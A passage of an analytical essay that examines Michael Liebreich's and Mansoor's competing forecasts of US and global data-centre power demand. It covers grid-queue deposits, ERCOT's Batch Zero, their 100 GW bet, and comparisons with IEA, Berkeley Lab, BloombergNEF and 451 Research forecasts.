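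Liebreich put the cost of a 500 MW data centre at $30 billion. Mansoor took this as proof that a $5 million deposit was reasonable, since no serious company would object to paying one six-thousandth of the cost of its project. Liebreich thought it showed that the deposit was too small to deter speculative requests, because a developer that can raise billions by selling part of its portfolio has little reason to refuse to pay it. Mansoor answered that the "real players" would pay, but this doesn't explain what would stop the others.

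For a speculator, the deposit is better compared with the value that a place in the queue adds to the site than with the $30 billion, because a speculator has no intention of buying the chips that make up much of that cost. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the place adds $100 million if a buyer comes along. A non-refundable deposit of $5 million is then worth paying if the chance of a sale is above 5%. A $25 million deposit requires a chance above 25%, which would deter many more people. If the deposit is refundable, the developer risks only the interest on the money while waiting.

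So a deposit can work, but Mansoor's looks too small to deter anyone who expects to sell a site at a large profit. It would do more to discourage duplicate requests, because a company filing the same 500 MW project with four utilities would have to put up $20 million instead of $5 million. A hyperscaler in a hurry might still consider that cheap.

Liebreich supported his case with an example from the solar industry. In the 2000s there was a shortage of the purified silicon used in most solar panels. Many solar companies wanted to float on the stock market, and analysts who knew little about the business asked them all whether they had secured enough silicon to deliver their plans. The companies therefore signed contracts at $400 or $500 a kilogram for silicon that had cost $20. After the bubble, the price fell back to $20. Liebreich said that the companies had acted rationally as individuals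 but irrationally as a group.

The analogy is a good answer to Mansoor. The solar companies paid 20 to 25 times the old price for silicon, a far heavier commitment than a few million dollars, because investors rewarded them for it. If investors now ask data-centre developers whether they have secured power, developers will pay for a place in the queue too. The analogy is less helpful for estimating demand. It shows how a shortage leads companies to overpay and overcommit, but grid planners need to know how many of the planned data centres will go ahead, and Liebreich did not give the equivalent figure for the solar factories.

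### What stricter rules did in Texas

Mansoor named Ohio as a place where the queue was shrinking, but gave no figures. Texas is a better test because it has introduced much tougher conditions than those he described. ERCOT used to study large requests one at a time. It is now moving to studying them in groups, to decide how much power each project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. It calls the first group Batch Zero.

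According to Vegas's presentation, to join, a project needed a qualifying engineering study by 10 July 2026, as well as a computer model of how its equipment would behave on the grid. Projects whose allocation the study will decide must also post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for 500 MW, which is at least five times Mansoor's figure. ERCOT will check a sample of developers for evidence such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the eventual users.

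ERCOT's preliminary count on 28 July was as follows.

| Status | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load, on the strength of earlier studies | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class not yet decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as allocated load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded for lack of a computer model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The conditions excluded about 59% of the requested power, nearly all of it because studies were missing, so the figure is weak evidence of whether deposits work. About 205 GW is still eligible, roughly 2.4 times the state's record peak demand. Liebreich told Mansoor that realistic growth was "minuscule" even compared with a cleaned-up queue, and on these figures he was right.

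The 65 GW of base load is the most useful number for judging Liebreich's range of 10 to 40 GW. If every base-load project went ahead and, like other recent Texas data centres, drew about half the power requested, the total would be about 32 GW, which is within his range. On the same assumption, all 205 GW of requests would draw about 102 GW. His range therefore requires most of the projects outside the base-load class to fail, be delayed beyond the forecast period or use very little power. That is possible, but it is a stronger claim than that the queue exceeds real demand.

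ERCOT's total queue grew by 178 GW in the first quarter of 2026, while the operator was preparing for stricter rules. It received 198 new requests that quarter, some probably from developers hurrying to file before the rules tightened. The total was still rising when Mansoor said that the queue had been cleaned up.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered audits of all data centres before ERCOT could approve their connections (Soos, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections and the ERCOT Batch Zero*, 2026), and ERCOT said it would miss its deadline for classifying projects. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reported that developers were also waiting for the state's utility regulator to decide whether they could get their deposits back. ERCOT issued conditional classifications on 3 September (Baker Botts, *ERCOT Batch Zero*, 2026) and aimed to complete the audit by December (Walton,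 *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

### Liebreich's advice to planners

Liebreich's first piece of advice is not to treat the queue as demand. "If you think the queue is the demand function, you are wrong," he said, and Mansoor agreed completely. Texas already has a rule, in force since March, that limits which large customers its forecasts after 2026 can include. They must have signed a connection agreement that meets the regulator's requirements, according to ERCOT (2026) slides for a legislative hearing. Liebreich also complains that people behave as if the whole queue were real. That is a fair criticism of the official forecasts, but it doesn't apply to the budget of Oncor, a Texas grid utility, whose $47.5 billion capital plan includes no spending tied to Batch Zero, according to Utility Dive.

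Mansoor thinks the exact amount of demand that data centres will add matters less than Liebreich believes. Grids are built for their busiest hours and on average run at about half their capacity, so a data centre that can cut its use during those hours needs less new infrastructure. He suggested that a grid able to connect 2 GW of data centres that never reduce their demand might connect 6 GW if they could reduce it for six hours a year. Liebreich replied that anyone planning new pylons still needs to know whether large data centres will add 50, 100 or 250 GW. He also doubts that a company with $60 billion invested in a data centre will want to slow its computing, though he has no objection to batteries or backup generators.

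His second piece of advice is to charge data-centre companies a lot and offer them a fast connection in return, because they are competing to build quickly. Some governments try to attract data centres with cheap electricity, which he called "completely wrong" in the March episode. In August he criticised the British energy secretary for offering discounted power in Scotland, because other electricity users would bear the cost, and for leaving the connection process as slow as before. He would rather promise a company its first computing power within 12 to 15 months and charge it accordingly. Mansoor agreed with this too, and said the hyperscalers were willing to pay for power plants and transmission lines.

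Smith's experience at National Grid supports the idea. British electricity is expensive by international standards, yet data-centre developers are keen to come, and their question is how soon they can connect. Varun Sivaram, whose company Emerald AI sells software that makes data centres more flexible, said in the same episode that US developers wanted 50 GW within three years but that the grid could connect only 25 GW by 2028. Both men have a commercial interest in faster connections, since National Grid has invested in Emerald AI. But if they are roughly right, there can be a real shortage of connections even when the queue is full of projects that will never be built.

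Charging for speed might also help to separate real requests from speculative ones, although Liebreich does not make this argument. A company with chips on order and a customer waiting loses money every month it lacks power, so it should be more willing to pay for an early connection than a developer that only wants to sell a site. However, the grid company must be able to deliver the connection on time, and new substations depend on scarce transformers and skilled workers. National Grid has therefore been steering developers towards places where closed industrial plants or coal-fired power stations have left spare connections, such as Blyth in north-east England.

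## How his numbers compare with later forecasts and construction

Liebreich's estimate has barely changed since December 2024, while most other forecasters have raised theirs. *The Pragmatic Climate Reset*, his two-part 2025 essay for BloombergNEF, is about climate policy and contains no new figure for data centres. In it, he criticises Tony Blair for treating the start of construction on Chinese coal plants as completion and their capacity as output, two mistakes that data-centre forecasters can also make.

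He returned to the subject in Cleaning Up's *Can Anyone Catch China's Clean Tech Lead?* (2026), which he and his co-host, Bryony Worthington, recorded in April. He expected data centres to be "in the tens of gigawatts, not in the hundreds of gigawatts". Jigar Shah had just posted a calculation of about 35 GW by 2030, which Liebreich took as support for his own 30 GW. Worthington was less sure because the pace of change kept surprising her. For example, she had not expected AI agents that people could run themselves to arrive that quarter.

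In the August episode of Cleaning Up, Mansoor told Liebreich to change his 2030 forecast. Liebreich declined but said that by 2032 "a more realistic number is probably 50". The two figures imply that companies will add 20 GW in 2031 and 2032, or 10 GW a year.

His reasons have changed more than his numbers. Efficiency took up much of the 2024 essay but plays little part in the 2026 conversations. He now mainly cites shortages of equipment and labour, the unreliability of connection queues, and a financial correction he considers almost certain. He also says he and Mansoor would agree on most things about 2040 or 2050, so their dispute is about speed.

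### The bet and Shah's build path

Mansoor proposed 100 GW of installed capacity within six years. Liebreich restated this as 100 GW of additional AI compute by 2032, and they shook hands on the bet. If Mansoor loses, he will take Liebreich to the best Indian restaurant in London. If Mansoor wins, Liebreich will fly over and buy him dinner.

They never settled which of these measures would decide the bet, and they set no starting date. Later in the conversation Mansoor called "60, 80, 100 gigawatt" a realistic range for 2032. He would lose the bet at two of those three figures, and the lowest is only 10 GW above Liebreich's.

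Liebreich's main argument against 100 GW starts from Shah's path to 34 GW by 2030. He takes 10 GW as the amount added in 2030 alone. He gives no figure for 2029, but 9 GW would bring the total for 2026 to 2030 to 34 GW. Reaching 100 GW would then take another 66 GW in two years, or 33 GW a year, which he calls "an improbable step change".

The arithmetic is right, but the jump is sudden partly because growth in Shah's path slows towards 2030. If annual additions instead grew by a steady 45% a year from 2.5 GW, they would also reach 100 GW by the end of 2032.

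| Year | Shah's path, then the additions needed for 100 GW (GW) | Steady growth of 45% a year (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 2027 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 2028 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 2029 | 9 | 11.1 |
| 2030 | 10 | 16.0 |
| 2031 | 33 | 23.2 |
| 2032 | 33 | 33.7 |
| Total, 2026 to 2032 | 100 | 100 |

The steady path has no sudden jump, though it still needs 13 times as much construction in 2032 as in 2025. The two paths stay close until 2028, by which time they have added 15 GW and 16.5 GW. If 2.5 GW is the right starting point, construction over the next two years will not show which path is more accurate.

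Shah's total also supports Liebreich's forecast less than Liebreich suggests. Shah counted AI compute added from 2026, while Liebreich's 30 GW covered all data centres from the end of 2024. Including 2025 brings Shah's total to 36.5 GW, and including non-AI data centres would raise it further.

Mansoor did not dispute the sums, but answered that regulation and markets were changing faster than he had seen in 30 years, and that "when there is a need, it will happen". His better argument came from manufacturers' order books, which turbine makers report on every quarter.

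A turbine order costs more than a place in the grid queue, so it is better evidence of demand. But Liebreich's solar industry example applies to orders too, because the solar companies had signed contracts for their overpriced silicon. A turbine maker's backlog may also include machines for other customers and other countries. Mansoor gave no backlog figures and did not explain how he infers data-centre demand from turbine orders.

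Development times favour Liebreich. In the BloombergNEF report *Power for AI*, Kou and Limandibhratha estimate that a US data centre typically takes about seven years to develop, with 4.8 years of preparation and 2.4 of building. At that pace, a project started after the two men made their bet would not open until the second half of 2033. To win, Mansoor therefore needs projects that developers had already begun or that they complete much faster than usual.

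### A financial correction and local opposition

In 2024 Liebreich gave no probability for a collapse in AI spending. He now says the chance of avoiding a correction before 2032 is "as close to zero as I can imagine". He says an investment of $2 trillion amounts to the hyperscalers' entire balance sheets, although it looks affordable next to their stock-market value, which he estimates at $15 trillion to $20 trillion. Much of the money, he says, goes on GPUs with a five-year life. He points out that investors also put too much money into canals, railways, electricity, telephones and the internet, and that each boom ended in a correction but left useful infrastructure behind.

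The cost of building 100 GW somewhat supports his argument. Liebreich estimates that a 1 GW data centre costs $60 billion. Shah told Roberts (2026), in *Doing data centers the not-dumb way*, that one could cost up to $50 billion and earn about $12 billion a year. That revenue would total $60 billion over the life of the chips, leaving little after paying for construction, electricity, staff and interest. At these prices, 100 GW would cost $5 trillion to $6 trillion, and adding 33 GW in one year would cost $1.7 trillion to $2 trillion. The four largest hyperscalers could together spend $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. Unless costs fall, annual spending on US data centres alone would have to be more than twice that by the early 2030s for Mansoor's forecast to be right.

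Mansoor agrees that a stock-market correction will "absolutely" happen, and that it is fair to ask when AI revenue will justify the investment. But he thinks AI is spreading over about 10 years, while railways and electricity took 40 to 60. A faster spread is a reason to expect revenue sooner, but it also means companies must raise the money sooner, so a delay in revenue would hurt them more.

The weakness in Liebreich's argument is that he does not say when a crash would come. A crash in 2027 could stop many of the data centres due by 2030, but one in 2031 would come too late to affect the 2030 total, and some of the sites under construction at that point would still open by the end of 2032. He also does not say how many gigawatts a crash would remove, and it is unclear whether his 50 GW already allows for one. If it does, he must expect companies to build faster before the crash than Shah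 expects. If it doesn't, 50 GW is too high by his own reasoning.

Mansoor also expects public opposition to be the biggest obstacle over the next five years, ahead of a crash or a shortage of turbines, and that helps Liebreich's side of the bet. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) cites a count by Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security firm, in which opposition blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of projects in 2025. In 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, for up to a year. Latitude Media reported that 15 state legislatures had considered temporary bans, although nearly half of those bills had already failed.

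### Later forecasts in common units

In 2025 the IEA forecast that the world's data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. The extra 530 TWh equals an average draw of about 60 GW, a third more than Liebreich's 45 GW would draw even if it all ran continuously.

The US half of his estimate is close to this forecast. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reports the IEA's figure for the United States in 2030 as about 430 TWh. The laboratory's own estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). The difference is 238 TWh, or 27 GW of average draw. Liebreich's 30 GW would draw about 26 GW at the 86% load factor used earlier. He also expected US capacity to slightly more than double, and 430 TWh is 2.2 times 192 TWh.

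His figure for other countries was much further from the IEA's forecast, which implies that their electricity use will grow by 292 TWh, or 33 GW of average draw. He had allowed for at most 15 GW of capacity.

The IEA has since changed its worldwide forecast only slightly. Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) puts the November forecast at roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, in a scenario based on governments' stated policies. That would add about 67 GW of average draw.

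Forecasts for the United States have risen much more. Smith and colleagues expect data centres there to use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Their central figure is an increase of 457 TWh, or 52 GW of average draw. Even the low end adds 38 GW, more than Liebreich's 30 GW could draw at full power. The range is 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity, which includes the SemiAnalysis forecast of nearly 15% that he rejected in 2024. EPRI's highest 2024 scenario, 9.1%, was close to his own estimate and is just below the range.

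Smith and colleagues use a method broadly similar to the IEA's, and attribute the gap between the two forecasts to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips. Their forecast includes more recent sales data. It is still based on chip sales, so Liebreich's objections from 2024 apply to it. They say they did not model changes in supply chains, regulation or the availability of grid power, which are the limits he now emphasises. They also warn that shipment forecasts become less certain beyond the period covered by orders, which is six months to two years. About 40% of the growth they expect comes in 2029 and 2030, but even if they are right only as far as 2028, the United States will have added 31 GW of average draw by then.

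Their report also contains evidence that chip counts can be too high. They lowered their estimates of past electricity use, partly because companies had shipped fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than earlier data showed. The correction was small, and the new estimate for 2024 was still within their earlier range.

BloombergNEF has raised its forecast the most. Its earlier forecast, by Kou and Limandibhratha, had US data-centre demand rising from almost 35 GW in 2024 to 78 GW in 2035. That is 43 GW in 11 years, a slower pace than Liebreich's 30 GW in six. They said they were being conservative because building is difficult, not because they doubted the market for AI. In December 2025 BloombergNEF raised the forecast to about 106 GW, and in 2026 it raised it again to 194 GW.

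The latest increase came from new projects entering the pipeline, most of them from developers who have never built a data centre. Latitude Media reports that BloombergNEF applies historical completion rates to such projects, and that Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, conceded that these rates could be "too generous". The forecast also includes many sites where developers plan to generate their own power. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants, but only a small share is under construction, and most have no named equipment supplier. Liebreich lists GPUs among the shortages, but BloombergNEF found that manufacturers are making more than enough chips to meet demand.

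BloombergNEF's worldwide forecast has also roughly doubled, from Kou and Limandibhratha's 1,200 TWh for 2035 to 2,354 TWh in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published in November. The report also supports Mansoor's claim that utilities can shrink their queues. It cites an Ohio utility whose new tariff cut its pipeline from more than 30 GW to 13 GW.

The highest of these forecasts for 2030 comes from 451 Research, part of S&P Global, which expects data centres to need 183 GW from the US grid. A year earlier it had forecast 117 GW. Chris Taylor, whose company develops battery storage and hopes to sell it to data centres, told S&P Global that he would bet on a lower figure, but that even the lowest estimate was "a shockingly large number".

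| Forecast | Area | Period | Average draw added (GW) | Capacity added (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liebreich, 2024 | US | to 2030 | about 26 | 30 |
| Liebreich, 2024 | Rest of world | to 2030 | at most 13 | at most 15 |
| IEA, 2025 | US | 2024–2030 | 27 | – |
| IEA, 2025 | Rest of world | 2024–2030 | 33 | – |
| EPRI, 2026 | US | 2024–2030 | 23 to 69 | – |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | US | 2024–2030 | 52 | 104 |
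| 451 Research, 2026 | US | 2025–2030 | – | 119 |
| BloombergNEF, earlier forecast | US | 2024–2035 | 33 | 43 |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 | US | 2024–2035 | – | about 159 |

The EPRI row uses 390 to 800 TWh, which Smith and colleagues give as EPRI's range for 2030. The bottom of that range is below Liebreich's estimate, so research from Mansoor's own institute did not rule that estimate out. Mansoor told Liebreich that the report was already obsolete.

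The capacity column mixes different measures. Smith and colleagues count the grid connections that data centres will need and assume that data centres use, on average, half of what they reserve, so 52 GW of average draw becomes 104 GW of capacity. On their forecast, Mansoor would win the bet two years early if it is about grid connections, at least if he may count from the end of 2024, but he would be only halfway to the target in 2030 if it is about average draw.

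The starting date matters almost as much. BloombergNEF's latest forecast works out at about 14 GW a year if growth is even. The total added by the end of 2032 is then 116 GW counting from the end of 2024, but 87 GW counting from the end of 2026.

### What companies have built so far

According to 451 Research, the grid power supplied to US data centres rose by 25% in 2025 to 64.4 GW, when the firm had expected only 58 GW by the end of the year. The one-year increase of about 13 GW is five times Shah's 2.5 GW.

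The two numbers measure different things. The 13 GW includes cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres, and it is closer to capacity than to average use. On these figures, the grid supplied about 51.5 GW to data centres in 2024. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 TWh that year, an average of only 22 GW. If the same ratio held in 2025, the extra 13 GW would correspond to about 5.5 GW of average use.

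Electricity use gives a somewhat lower figure. If US data centres' use grew by 17% in 2025, the worldwide rate the IEA reported, it rose by about 33 TWh, or 3.7 GW of average draw. US growth may well have been faster, and a site that opened in December would add little to the year's total.

Shah's 2.5 GW is therefore plausible as the average draw of new AI machines in the United States. It is much too low as a measure of all the data-centre capacity added in 2025, which Liebreich meant to forecast with his 30 GW.

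Growth rates can be compared whatever unit is used for capacity. Liebreich expected US capacity to slightly more than double in six years, which requires growth of about 13% a year. It grew by 25% in 2025, based on 451 Research's figures, and at that rate it would double by early 2028. The firm does not expect growth to slow in 2026. Its forecasts for Virginia, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Georgia and Indiana alone add up to about 12 GW of growth.

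His worldwide figure leaves more room for growth. A 17% rise from 415 TWh is about 71 TWh, or 8 GW of average draw. If data centres added that much every year, the total increase would reach 48 GW by 2030, slightly above his 45 GW. He could still be roughly right if growth stopped accelerating, provided he meant average draw. If he meant capacity, growth at 2025's pace would already be too fast for his figure to hold.

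The starting point also changes how hard the bet looks. For Mansoor to win, annual additions must grow by 45% every year until 2032 if they start at 2.5 GW a year, but by about 3% if they start at 13 GW. Liebreich's case that 100 GW is improbable depends on the lower starting figure, and therefore on a strict reading of "AI compute".
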